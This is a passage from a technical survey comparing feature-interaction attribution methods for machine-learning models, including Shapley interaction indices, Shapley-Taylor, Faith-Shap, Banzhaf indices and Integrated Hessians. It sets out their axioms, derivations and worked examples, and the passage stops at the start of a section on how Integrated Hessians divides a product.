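Dhamdhere and colleagues explain the weights with a random ordering. Glue the members of S into one artificial player, shuffle it with the remaining features, and take the discrete derivative of S in the context of whatever comes before it. In a pure interaction on a larger set T, this derivative is 1 only if all the other members of T come first, which has probability 1/(|T|−|S|+1). So the index can also be written in terms of Möbius coefficients:

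I(v, S) = Σ over T ⊇ S of a(T)/(|T|−|S|+1).

When S is a single feature, both formulas reduce to the Shapley value. The single-feature scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x'), so the full list is complete only if the scores of the larger sets sum to zero. On function A, the two features get 1/2 each and the pair gets 1, so the scores total 2 for a model whose output is 1.

Ignoring the single-feature scores doesn't solve the problem. In function B, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, the only interaction is worth c. Each pair gets c/2, because the third feature comes before the pair, treated as one feature, in half of the orderings. The three pairs therefore total 3c/2. For a product of n features, each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs gets 1/(n−1), so the total is n/2. With 20 features, the pair scores add up to 10, although the model's output is 1.

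The inflation depends on the number of features in the interaction, so no single correction factor removes it. It can also change which pair looks most important. For the model 0.3·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅x₆, SII gives {1,2} a score of 0.3 and {3,4} a score of 1/3, so {3,4} ranks higher. Dividing the four-way term equally among its six pairs would instead give {3,4} a score of 1/6, and it would rank lower.

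On the majority function D, SII gives every pair 0 and the triple −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues find both scores unintuitive, since two of the three features are enough for a majority. However, the −2 is the triple's Möbius coefficient, and their own Shapley-Taylor index gives the triple the same score at order 3. At that order, Shapley-Taylor also gives each pair 1 and each single feature 0, so its scores add up to 1.

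The mismatch grows with the number of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues plotted the sum of the majority function's SII scores over all sets of features and found that it diverges and alternates in sign, although the function's output stays at 1. For 3, 5, 7 and 9 features, the formula gives totals of −1, 7, −33 and 191. With five features, each single feature gets 1/5, every set of two, three or four gets 0, and the full set gets 6. The Möbius coefficients of the same function are also large (1 for each of the ten triples, −3 for each of the five sets of four, and 6 for the full set), but they add up to 1.

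Dhamdhere and colleagues also report that, for any given number of features, all scores for sets of two or more have the same sign. This is not true for four features, where their definition counts two as a majority, because each set of three gets −1/2 and the full set gets +3.

### Subtracting the pair scores from the Shapley values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, made SII complete at order 2 by changing the main effects. Their SHAP interaction values split each pair's SII score equally between two matrix entries, Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ, and define the main effect as what remains of the Shapley value:

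Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ over j ≠ i of Φᵢⱼ.

Each row of the matrix then adds up to a Shapley value, and the whole matrix adds up to the change in output.

One of the paper's examples is a small decision tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and about 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Lundberg and colleagues remove a feature by averaging over its possible values, so v is 20 with nothing known, 40 with one symptom known and 80 with both. The Shapley values are 30 each. The discrete derivative is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, and subtracting half of it from each symptom's Shapley value leaves a main effect of 20. The two main effects and the interaction, at 20 each, add up to the 60-point rise in v.

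When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide those 60 points between the two symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split. This result gives some support to symmetry but little to completeness, because the task was to divide a total.

The table compares SII with SHAP interaction values on the four test functions. Each SHAP pair score combines that pair's two matrix entries.

| Function | Output | SII: each feature; each pair | Sum | SHAP interaction values: each main effect; each pair | Sum |
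|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2; 1 | 2 | 0; 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 + c | 1 + c/3; c/2 | 3 + 5c/2 | 1 − c/6; c/2 | 3 + c |
| C | 0 | 0; −2 | −2 | 1; −2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1/3; 0 | 1 | 1/3; 0 | 1 |

On function B, each feature belongs to two pairs and loses half of c/2 to each, so its main effect is 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues mistakenly print 1 − c/3, although their own formula gives 1 − c/6. The printed value violates completeness, because three main effects of 1 − c/3 and three pair scores of c/2 add up to 3 + c/2, not 3 + c.

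Their objection to these main effects still holds after the correction, although the main effects turn negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. At c = 9, each main effect is −1/2, yet each feature adds 1 on its own and never lowers the output. For a product of 20 features, the pair scores still total 10, so the main effects must total −9 for the sum to equal the output of 1. In a pure interaction of m features with output 1, each feature has a main effect of 1/m − 1/2, which is negative for every m above 2. These negative scores violate the axiom of Fujimoto and colleagues that forbids them when no discrete derivative is negative.

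Function D shows a different limit. SII happens to be complete for D at order 2 because the pair scores are 0, so the subtraction changes nothing. But SII gives D the same explanation as the additive model x₁/3 + x₂/3 + x₃/3, and a user who checked only that the scores add up would find nothing wrong.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) claims uniqueness guarantees for SHAP interaction values similar to those for Shapley values. Roubens and Grabisch's theorem does show that SII is the only index satisfying a set of axioms that includes their recursive axiom. But SII's single-feature scores are the Shapley values, and the theorem doesn't cover the main effects that SHAP interaction values define by subtracting a feature's interaction values from its Shapley value.

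### Higher orders

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the subtraction to any order n. Their n-Shapley values keep the SII scores for sets of size n and correct the smaller sets each time the order rises:

Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B_(n−|S|) · Σ over U ⊇ S with |U| = n of I(v, U).

The B's are Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0. The method gives Shapley values at n = 1 and SHAP interaction values at n = 2.

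At order 3, the triple in function B gets a score of c. Each pair's score falls from c/2 to c/2 − c/2 = 0, and each main effect becomes 1 − c/6 + c/6 = 1. These scores are the Möbius coefficients, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values always equal them when n reaches the number of features. As n increases to that number, a main effect can fall and then rise. With c = 6, for example, the main effect of feature 1 is 3 at order 1, 0 at order 2 and 1 at order 3.

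This instability comes only from interactions larger than the chosen order. Bordt and von Luxburg show that if a model has none, n-Shapley values recover its separate terms exactly, which is why the scores for functions A and C are correct at order 2. A user can therefore check for larger interactions by raising the order and seeing whether the scores change. When Bordt and von Luxburg did this for a random forest that predicts income, they found that the forest relied on interactions among many features at once. For such a model, a user can learn little from main effects at order 2 about what a feature does alone.

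Computing the scores exactly takes exponentially many model evaluations in general, so software usually estimates them from sampled feature sets. The estimates may not add up to the prediction even when the exact scores do. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) proved in *SHAP-IQ* that their estimator preserves the correct sum for n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index, but found that it does not for Faith-Shap.

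### Interaction sensitivity

Janizek and colleagues also propose an axiom for the case where an input differs from the baseline in only two features, i and j. If the output changes, interaction sensitivity requires

Γᵢᵢ + Γⱼⱼ + 2Γᵢⱼ = f(x) − f(x'),

and every score that involves another feature must be 0. It follows from completeness together with the rule that an unchanged feature gets no credit. The condition that the output changes is unnecessary: for exclusive-or, scores of 1, 1 and −2 correctly add up to 0.

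Sensitivity is weaker than completeness because it covers only cases where two features change. For example, an order-2 method could report the Möbius coefficients of single features and pairs and discard the rest. It would pass every two-feature test, but its scores on function B would add up to 3 instead of 3 + c.

In their comparison of methods, Janizek and colleagues list SII as satisfying interaction sensitivity but not completeness. Taken literally, the claim about interaction sensitivity is wrong. Function A has only two features, both of which change, and the Shapley values plus the pair score add up to 2 instead of 1.

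The verdict could rest on other main effects. With those of Lundberg and colleagues, SII passes on function A, but it is then also complete and should get credit for both. If the main effect of i is instead its effect alone, v(i) − v(∅), both verdicts are right, because the scores always add up correctly with two features but sum to 3 + 3c/2 for function B. However, those main effects are not SII's own scores. Under a looser reading, some score must be non-zero when the output changes, and unchanged features must get 0. SII satisfies this with its own scores, since its Shapley values add up to the change and so cannot all be 0.

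### Interaction strength or shares of a total

The main defence of SII is that its pair scores are meant as extra information about which players work well or badly together, not as shares of the group's winnings. Gevaert and Saeys point out that game theorists already have the Shapley value for dividing the winnings among individual players, so it would make no sense to pay two players again as a pair.

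On this view, the scale of the scores is clear without completeness. A pair's SII score is an average discrete derivative, in the same units as the model's output. It also equals feature i's Shapley value when feature j is always present minus its Shapley value when j is always absent. The scores of different pairs overlap, so adding them up counts the same effect several times.

Gevaert and Saeys reply that machine learning poses a different problem. An explanation divides a function's behaviour among single inputs and groups of inputs. These effects are separate, so a pair can receive its own share of the output. Fumagalli and colleagues also call completeness desirable in machine learning, but they consider it an open question which extension of the Shapley value to interactions is right.

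The choice between completeness and SII's recursive axiom is less subjective when the user has a particular question, although Janizek and colleagues say it "seems subjective". For example, a user who wants to know how strongly one drug changes another's effect can use SII, because they don't need to add up the scores. To report what fraction of a prediction came from interactions, they would need a complete method, and SII's raw pair scores would mislead them.

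The n-Shapley values partly serve both purposes, since the largest sets keep their SII scores and all the scores together add up to the prediction. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for causal models, where v(S) is the expected outcome after setting the features in S to chosen values. The method makes the total correct by adjusting the scores of smaller sets, so a feature can have a negative main effect even if it never lowers the output.

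## Three ways to single out one index: recursion, distribution and faithfulness

For single features, only the Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null axiom and completeness. At order 2, these axioms don't determine how each interaction is split between main effects and pairs, which leaves one free parameter for every interaction size from 2 upwards. With 10 features, there are 9 free parameters at order 2 and 17 at order 3, and every choice of their values satisfies all four axioms.

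Researchers have tried three further requirements to single out one index. The oldest derives a pair's score from the scores of single features. The second specifies which sets get the credit for large interactions, and the third requires the scores to predict v as closely as possible.

### Recursion

Roubens and Grabisch's recursive axiom measures how one feature changes the score of another:

I(v, ij) = I(v with j always present, i) − I(v with j always absent, i).

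For a larger set S, the rule makes the same comparison for the score of S without j.

The recursion axiom requires a choice of single-feature scores, and choosing Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index (SII). For pairs, the proof is one subtraction. Fixing feature j as present or absent leaves d − 1 features. With j present, the Shapley value of i is a weighted average of v(T∪ij) − v(T∪j) over the contexts T, and with j absent it is a weighted average of v(T∪i) − v(T). Both averages use the weights |T|!(d−2−|T|)!/(d−1)!, which are also SII's weights. Subtracting the second average from the first therefore gives the weighted average of the pair's discrete derivative, which is SII.

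This also helps explain why SII is zero for the majority function D. If voter 2 is always present, one more vote is enough for a majority, so voters 1 and 3 have Shapley values of 1/2 each. If voter 2 is always absent, a majority needs both of the other votes, so their values are again 1/2 each. Voter 2's presence therefore affects when voter 1's vote matters, but leaves its average effect unchanged.

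A different starting point gives a different index. The Banzhaf value of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all sets without it, each counted equally. The same subtraction then gives the Banzhaf interaction index:

I(v, S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / 2^(d−|S|).

The axioms for the Banzhaf value replace completeness with 2-efficiency, which requires that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the three-voter majority function, each voter's Banzhaf value is 1/2. If voters 1 and 2 merge into a bloc, the bloc decides every vote and scores 1, which equals the sum of their separate scores. The Shapley value violates 2-efficiency because the bloc would score 1 while its members had 1/3 each. The Banzhaf value violates completeness because the three voters' values add up to 3/2, while the function's output is 1.

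The usual objection to the recursive axiom is that it exists only to force a unique answer. Gevaert and Saeys report this criticism, and Tsai and colleagues agree that the axiom is less natural than Shapley's. A remark by Fujimoto and colleagues supports the objection. Once the single-feature scores are known, recursion determines the scores for all larger groups of features, so linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom are needed only for single features.

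Fujimoto and colleagues call the recursion axiom "tailor-made", but they also supplied the best reply to that objection. They call a set of features a partnership if adding some but not all of its members never changes the output. Their replacement axiom requires a partnership to score the same as it would if its members were merged into one feature. Suppose a text model receives a rare word as two fragments, and its output changes only when both are present. The pair must then get the Shapley value that the whole word would get as a single feature. They proved that this axiom is equivalent to recursion, given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships.

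The partnership condition also explains why SII's pair scores add up to too much. In a product of n features, any two form a partnership. Merging them leaves a product of n − 1 features, so the pair's score is 1/(n − 1). Each pair receives the full share of a merged feature even though the pairs overlap.

Another rule for partnerships seems about as reasonable but gives a different index. It requires a partnership's score to be a multiple of each member's score, and the multiple may depend only on the partnership's size. With Shapley values for single features, this rule gives the chaining index of Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. A pair in a product of n features then scores 2/n instead of 1/(n−1).

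Recursion and completeness can both hold, but only if the single-feature scores are not Shapley values. In a pure interaction of m features, recursion makes a pair's score equal to a single feature's score in a pure interaction of m − 1. Completeness at order 2 then requires single-feature scores of 1, 0, 1/3, −1/4 and 7/10 for m = 1 to 5. Such an index has little use as an explanation, because every pair in a pure interaction of five features would score −1/4, although all five features are needed to produce a positive output.

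### Interaction distribution

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept completeness and replaced recursion with the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a function is a pure interaction on a set T, every proper subset of T with fewer than k features must score 0 in an explanation of order k. Main effects in an order-2 explanation therefore contain no share of any interaction.

With the other four axioms, this determines every score. Take a pure interaction on T with m features and output 1.

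- Sets that contain a feature outside T score 0 by the null axiom.
- If m ≤ k, every proper subset of T has fewer than k features and scores 0, so completeness gives T itself a score of 1.
- If m > k, subsets with fewer than k features score 0. By symmetry and completeness, the subsets of size k share the output equally, and each gets 1 divided by the number of such subsets.

Linearity extends these scores to every v. The result is the Shapley-Taylor index (STI). At order 2 the main effect is v(i) − v(∅), and the pair score is

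I(v, ij) = Σ over T ⊇ {i, j} of 2a(T) / [|T|(|T|−1)].

The pair score is (2/d) times the sum, over all contexts T, of the discrete derivative Δ_ij v(T) divided by C(d−1, |T|), where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

For function B, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, each main effect is 1 and each pair gets c/3. Most people would probably assign these values from the formula. For majority, each main effect is 0 and each pair gets 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this reasonable because no single voter can produce a majority.

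Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom favours the largest sets. In a 20-word sentence, STI's main effect for a word is its effect on an otherwise blank text. The word's effects in the other 524,287 contexts count only towards the pair scores, which also include every interaction of three or more words.

Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that the scores of the largest sets are mixtures, but answer that a higher order reduces the mixing, though it makes the explanation longer. Unlike n-Shapley values, a set's STI score stays fixed once the order exceeds the set's size, and it equals the set's Möbius coefficient. For function B, the main effect under STI stays at 1 from order 2 on.

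A second derivation of STI makes it look less dependent on a special axiom. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* treats the Shapley value of feature i as the output of a new game, in which i is always a player and the other features join one at a time. The score of i as the only player is its main effect, and the Shapley value of another feature j in the new game measures how much j influences i.

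In the majority function, voter 1's Shapley value is 0 when voter 1 is alone, 1/2 with one other voter in the game and 1/3 with both. Adding voter 2 raises this value by 1/2 if voter 3 is absent and lowers it by 1/6 if voter 3 is present, for an average change of 1/6. Voter 1 has the same influence on voter 2. The two influences add up to STI's pair score of 1/3, and the paper proves that this equality always holds.

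### Faithfulness

Tsai and colleagues started from another property of Shapley values. Adding up the scores of the features in S gives an estimate of v(S), and Shapley values are the best estimates of this kind under a certain weighting of the sets. At order k, the estimate also includes the scores of the pairs and larger groups inside S. A faithful index minimises the weighted squared error

Σ over S ⊆ N of μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ k of I(v, T)]².

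Here the empty set also has a score, which acts as a constant term. The weight μ(S) determines how much an error at S matters, and an infinite weight means the estimate must be exact there.

Every faithful index satisfies linearity. It satisfies symmetry exactly when μ(S) depends only on the size of S, and completeness exactly when μ is infinite for the empty set and for the full set. The null axiom is harder to satisfy. Consider x₁x₂ with a third feature that the function ignores, and fit single-feature scores that are exact at both ends. Let each one-feature set have weight w₁ and each two-feature set weight w₂. The best score for feature 3 works out as

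(w₁ − w₂) / [3(w₁ + w₂)].

If w₁ is twice w₂, feature 3, the ignored feature, gets 1/9 and the other two get 4/9 each, because the fit spreads its errors over all three features. Feature 3 gets zero only when the two weights are equal.

Tsai and colleagues proved that the null axiom holds if μ(S) is the probability of drawing S when each feature is included independently. If μ must also be finite and symmetric, only a two-parameter family remains. The parameters are the weighted shares of sets that contain a given feature and a given pair, respectively. Apart from the independent case, the weights they recommend are equivalent to drawing a probability t from a beta distribution and then including each feature with probability t.

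Adding 2-efficiency, extended to interactions, leaves only the index fitted with equal weights for all sets, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. Its highest-order scores equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index, but its lower-order scores differ because it fits all orders together. The method predates this name, and *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) credits the unweighted fit to Hammer and Holzman and its extension to any order to Grabisch and colleagues.

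Adding completeness instead gives Faith-Shap. The weight of a set with s features, neither empty nor full, is proportional to

(d−1) / [C(d, s) · s(d−s)].

With 11 features, the 11 single-feature sets together weigh three times as much as the 462 sets of five. At order 2, the general formula for the scores simplifies to

- I(v, ij) = Σ over T ⊇ {i, j} of 6a(T) / [|T|(|T|+1)]
- I(v, i) = a(i) − Σ over T containing i with |T| ≥ 3 of 2(|T|−2)·a(T) / [|T|(|T|+1)].

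For the majority function, these formulas give each feature 1/3 and each pair 0. The resulting estimates are 1/3 for one voter and 2/3 for two, while the true outputs are 0 and 1. STI's estimates are 0 and 1/3. Over the six sets of one or two voters, the total squared error is 2/3 for Faith-Shap and 4/3 for STI. Faith-Shap therefore approximates v better, but its explanation is additive and does not show that a majority needs more than one vote.

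Tsai and colleagues present faithfulness as a milder requirement than recursion or distribution because Shapley values already satisfy it. This is a fair account of where the requirement comes from, but their theorem shows that Faith-Shap is unique only among indices that arise from a best fit. STI satisfies the same linearity, symmetry, null and completeness axioms but does not arise from a best fit.

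### Scores at order 2

The table gives the single-feature score first, then the pair score. The column for pure interactions applies when m ≥ 2, and the other two columns follow from it by linearity.

| Index | Pure interaction of m features | Function B | Function D (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1/m; 1/(m−1) | 1 + c/3; c/2 | 1/3; 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(m−1); 1/2^(m−2) | 1 + c/4; c/2 | 1/2; 0 |
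| STI | 0; 2/[m(m−1)] | 1; c/3 | 0; 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −2(m−2)/[m(m+1)]; 6/[m(m+1)] | 1 − c/6; c/2 | 1/3; 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −(m−2)/2^(m−1); 1/2^(m−2) | 1 − c/4; c/2 | 1/2; 0 |

STI and the two faithful indices all reproduce functions A and C exactly, because neither has an interaction of more than two features. They differ only in how they represent larger interactions using pairs and single features.

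Faith-Shap also produces two of the results for which Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize SII. Faith-Shap gives every pair in the majority function a score of 0, and its main effects in function B turn negative when c exceeds 6. SHAP interaction values, the version of SII that subtracts pair scores from Shapley values, have the same scores and the same threshold. Since Faith-Shap satisfies completeness, these results are not consequences of failing it.

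The negative main effects follow from the size of the pair scores. In any index that satisfies the four shared axioms, a feature's main effect plus half the sum of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. In a pure interaction of m features, the main effects are therefore negative whenever each pair gets more than 2/[m(m−1)]. STI gives each pair exactly this score, so its main effects are zero, while Faith-Shap gives each pair more. At order 2, the same relation yields Faith-Shap's main effects directly from its pair scores, although Fumagalli and colleagues note that no simple expression in discrete derivatives is known for its lower-order scores in general.

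The indices differ more for larger interactions. For a product of 20 features, the pair scores total 10 under SII, about 2.7 under Faith-Shap, 1 under STI and 0.0007 under either Banzhaf index. Faith-Shap's total stays below 3 however many features the product has, while SII's total has no upper limit. The Banzhaf total is almost zero because the product is non-zero for only one of about a million sets, and an unweighted fit can ignore that set with almost no error.

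### One derivative with different weights

The random joining probability that Fujimoto and colleagues use to describe pair scores also has a geometric form. The multilinear extension of v, written g(x₁, …, x_d), is the expected output when each feature i is present independently with probability xᵢ. Setting all these probabilities to the same number t traces the diagonal from the baseline (t = 0) to the explained input (t = 1). At each point on it, the mixed derivative ∂²g/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the pair's expected discrete derivative when every other feature joins the context with probability t. It equals

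Σ over T ⊇ {i, j} of a(T) · t^(|T|−2).

For function B, this derivative is ct. For majority, it is 1 − 2t, which falls from 1 to −1 as the third voter becomes more likely to be present. The pair scores average the derivative with different weights on t.

| Pair score at order 2 | Weight on t | Pair in a pure interaction of 4 | Chance of an empty context with 11 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
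| STI | 2(1−t) | 1/6 | 2/11 |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1−t) | 3/10 | 1/22 |
| Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf | all at t = 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/512 |
| Chaining index | 2t | 1/2 | 1/55 |

STI's weight is largest near the baseline, where few other features are present. Its name comes from the Taylor series of g along the diagonal. The first-order term at the baseline gives the main effects, and the remainder term, which contains the factor 1 − t, gives the pair scores. Faith-Shap's weight is the density of the median of three uniform random draws, so it is small when very few or nearly all of the other features are present.

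SII, Faith-Shap and the two Banzhaf indices have weights that are symmetric about t = 1/2. In a function of three features, the derivative is a straight line in t, and averaging it with any symmetric weight gives its value at the midpoint, so the four indices agree on every pair in functions B and D. Their pair scores can differ only in functions of four or more features, so small textbook examples tend to make the indices look more alike than they are.

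Symmetric weights also make a pair's score independent of the direction of comparison. Swapping the baseline and the explained input replaces t with 1 − t, which leaves those four indices' pair scores unchanged but turns STI's weight into that of the chaining index. For majority, STI gives each pair +1/3 when the explanation runs from no votes to three votes, and −1/3 when it runs from three votes to none. The output changes by the same amount in both cases, so the different sign comes from which contexts lie near the baseline. Anyone who chooses STI therefore also relies on the baseline being a natural starting point.

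*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the diagonal form to compute SII for decision trees, evaluating weighted Banzhaf scores at eight fixed values of t and combining them. The code is now part of XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models.

### Eleven people and a task with diminishing returns

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the case for Faith-Shap with 11 people who can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A group of s people, with s at least 2, produces s − p·s(s−1)/2, so each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts p through poor cooperation. They argue that a good explanation should give each person a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about −p. Their order-2 results for two values of p are below, with the score for a person first and the score for a pair second.

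| Index | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95; −0.091 | 0.95; −0.191 |
| STI | 0; 0.1 | 0; 0 |
| SII | 0.5; 0 | 0; −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51; −0.113 | 0.009; −0.213 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08; −0.113 | 1.08; −0.213 |

At p = 0.2, STI is zero for every person and every pair, even though the output rises to 3 with five or six people and falls back to 0 with all eleven. One person alone produces 0, so every main effect is 0, and the total left to divide equally among the 55 pairs is also 0. When a function treats all features alike, order-2 STI depends only on the outputs for no features, one feature and all features, so the outputs for groups of two to ten don't affect it.

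The pair scores differ only because of the rule that a person alone produces nothing. A pair's discrete derivative is 2 − p when nobody else is present, −1 − p when exactly one other person is, and −p in every larger context. Averaged over contexts, the two exceptions to −p add 0.2 to STI's pair score, 0.1 to SII's and 0.009 to Faith-Shap's, and subtract 0.014 from the Banzhaf scores. STI's pair score is therefore 0.2 − p, which is zero at p = 0.2. At p = 0.1 it is positive, even though any pair joining a group of two or more has a negative interaction.

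Faith-Shap clearly predicts v better than STI here. With p = 0.1, six people produce 4.5. Faith-Shap's scores give about 4.4, while STI's give 1.5. Faith-Shap does badly only for a single person, where it gives an output of 0.95 and the true output is 0. Tsai and colleagues regard 1 as the more reasonable individual effect because it describes what a person adds to most groups. Someone who wants to know what a person can do alone would prefer STI's 0.

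The example also disadvantages STI by stopping at order 2. At order 3 with p = 0.2, STI gives each pair 1.8 and each group of three −0.6. Those scores do show that two people achieve something together and that returns then fall, but the explanation has 231 scores instead of 66.

A second example from Tsai and colleagues has increasing returns. Eleven family members can each run a wind turbine that earns 3 units, and x turbines cost x + 2·log(x+1) to build, but a single turbine costs nothing because the family already owns one. Beyond the first, each extra turbine is cheaper than the last, so one would expect positive interactions. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and the Banzhaf indices give 0.09, while SII gives −0.12 and STI −0.29. The free first turbine has the same effect as the unproductive lone worker, with the sign reversed. In both examples the exception is close to the baseline,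 where STI puts the most weight. They show a real weakness of STI, but STI would do better than Faith-Shap if the exception arose only with half the features present.

### Later sets of axioms

*Joint Shapley values* (2021) obtains a unique complete index by letting features arrive in groups as well as one at a time. A set's score reflects the change in output when its members arrive together. For x₁ + x₂ at order 2, the first arrival is feature 1, feature 2 or both, with equal probability. Feature 1, feature 2 and the pair each score 2/3, although the function contains no interaction. The index measures a group's joint importance, which is a different quantity from the ones above.

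Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, question completeness itself. They write the Shapley value as a feature's effect alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions, which is the same split as STI's at order 2. Negative interactions then reduce the score of a feature whose role overlaps with that of others. Their example, with inputs of 0 or 1, is

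max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Feature 8 can raise the output by 7 and feature 4 by only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25.

Chang and colleagues therefore drop the negative discrete derivatives before averaging, which gives feature 8 a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4. The eight scores then total 32 for an output of 11, so they no longer divide the output among the features. The method also violates linearity, because dropping negative terms treats a function and its negative differently. It still suits someone looking for features that could have produced the output.

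*Coopetitive Index* (2025) axiomatises two measures of how far a group cooperates or competes. Both satisfy the same three axioms, and each has its own fourth axiom, which specifies how to measure cooperation and competition. As with SII, STI and Faith-Shap, several indices satisfy the shared axioms, and an additional axiom singles out one of them.

The 2026 *Metagame* paper proposes hierarchical efficiency, which requires a feature's single-feature score to equal its own effect plus the influence of every other feature on that score. For an index that scores pairs without a direction, half of each pair score counts as the influence on each member. When the single-feature scores are Shapley values, every order-2 index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null axiom and completeness meets this requirement. Hierarchical efficiency is useful for extending other attribution methods to pairs,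 but it doesn't distinguish STI from Faith-Shap.

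## Continuous inputs: Integrated Hessians and its axioms

SII, STI and the faithful indices depend only on the model's outputs at inputs where each feature takes either its baseline or its actual value. With baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), they score x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ identically, because both functions output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Integrated Hessians (IH), the method of Janizek and colleagues, also uses the model's slopes between the baseline and the input, so it scores the two functions differently.

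### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Gradients gives feature i a score φᵢ(x). As x varies, this score is itself a function of all the inputs, and if f is smooth, so is φᵢ. IH treats φᵢ as the model and computes the Integrated Gradients score of feature j for it:

Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ)(x).

To work this out for i ≠ j, start with φᵢ at any point y:

φᵢ(y) = (yᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(y − x'))/∂xᵢ dα.

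Here yⱼ appears only inside the integral, where α multiplies it. By the chain rule, differentiating with respect to yⱼ brings out a factor α:

∂φᵢ(y)/∂yⱼ = (yᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f(x' + α(y − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα.

Integrated Gradients then averages this slope over the points y = x' + β(x − x') on the line from baseline to input, and multiplies the average by xⱼ − x'ⱼ. At each such point yᵢ − x'ᵢ equals β(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), which supplies a factor β. The result is

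Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x' + αβ(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

For i = j, yᵢ also appears in the factor outside the integral, so the product rule adds a term with a first derivative:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + αβ(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x' + αβ(x − x'))/∂xᵢ² dα dβ.

Janizek and colleagues misprint the last derivative as ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give the correct form.

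The double integral reduces to a single one. The product t of two independent uniform draws has density −ln t, so

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (−t ln t) · ∂²f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dt.

IH is therefore, up to a constant, a weighted average of mixed partial derivatives along the straight line. The weight is zero at both ends and largest about 37% of the way from the baseline. Janizek and colleagues approximate the integrals with a finite sum. They found that fewer than 300 sample points were enough for any given problem, and that about 50 were often enough.

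### Completeness, self-completeness and linearity

Both completeness properties follow from the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The score φᵢ is zero at the baseline, because its first factor, xᵢ − x'ᵢ, is zero there. Applying completeness to φᵢ as the model gives

Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ(x) = φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x') = φᵢ(x).

Each row of the IH matrix thus adds up to an Integrated Gradients score. Those scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), so all the entries in the matrix do too. Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness.

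Self-completeness says that if feature i has no interactions (Γᵢⱼ = 0 for every j ≠ i), then Γᵢᵢ = φᵢ(x). It is a special case of the row sum. In an additive model f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), all pair scores are zero and each main effect Γᵢᵢ is fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ), the change that feature i causes.

Butler and colleagues write Aᵢ for the operator that turns a model f into the function φᵢ. Aᵢ is linear because differentiation and integration are both linear. Linearity therefore carries over to IH, which applies two of these operators in sequence, AᵢAⱼ. The same reasoning covers AᵢAⱼAₖ, which extends IH to order 3. The scores at each order add up to those at the order below.

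Butler and colleagues checked these identities on a model they fitted to 500 noisy samples of 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈. Single-feature scores were about the same whether they computed them directly or summed the pair scores, and the pattern of pair scores matched the formula.

IH needs a single baseline. When there is no natural choice, Janizek and colleagues average the same formulas over baselines drawn from the training data and call the result Expected Hessians. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output over those baselines. They describe this as applying Expected Gradients to itself, where Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines, but their formula uses the same baseline in both steps. If the two steps drew their baselines independently, the entry Γ₁₂ for the function x₁x₂ would be lower by half the covariance of the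 two features.

### How IH divides a product

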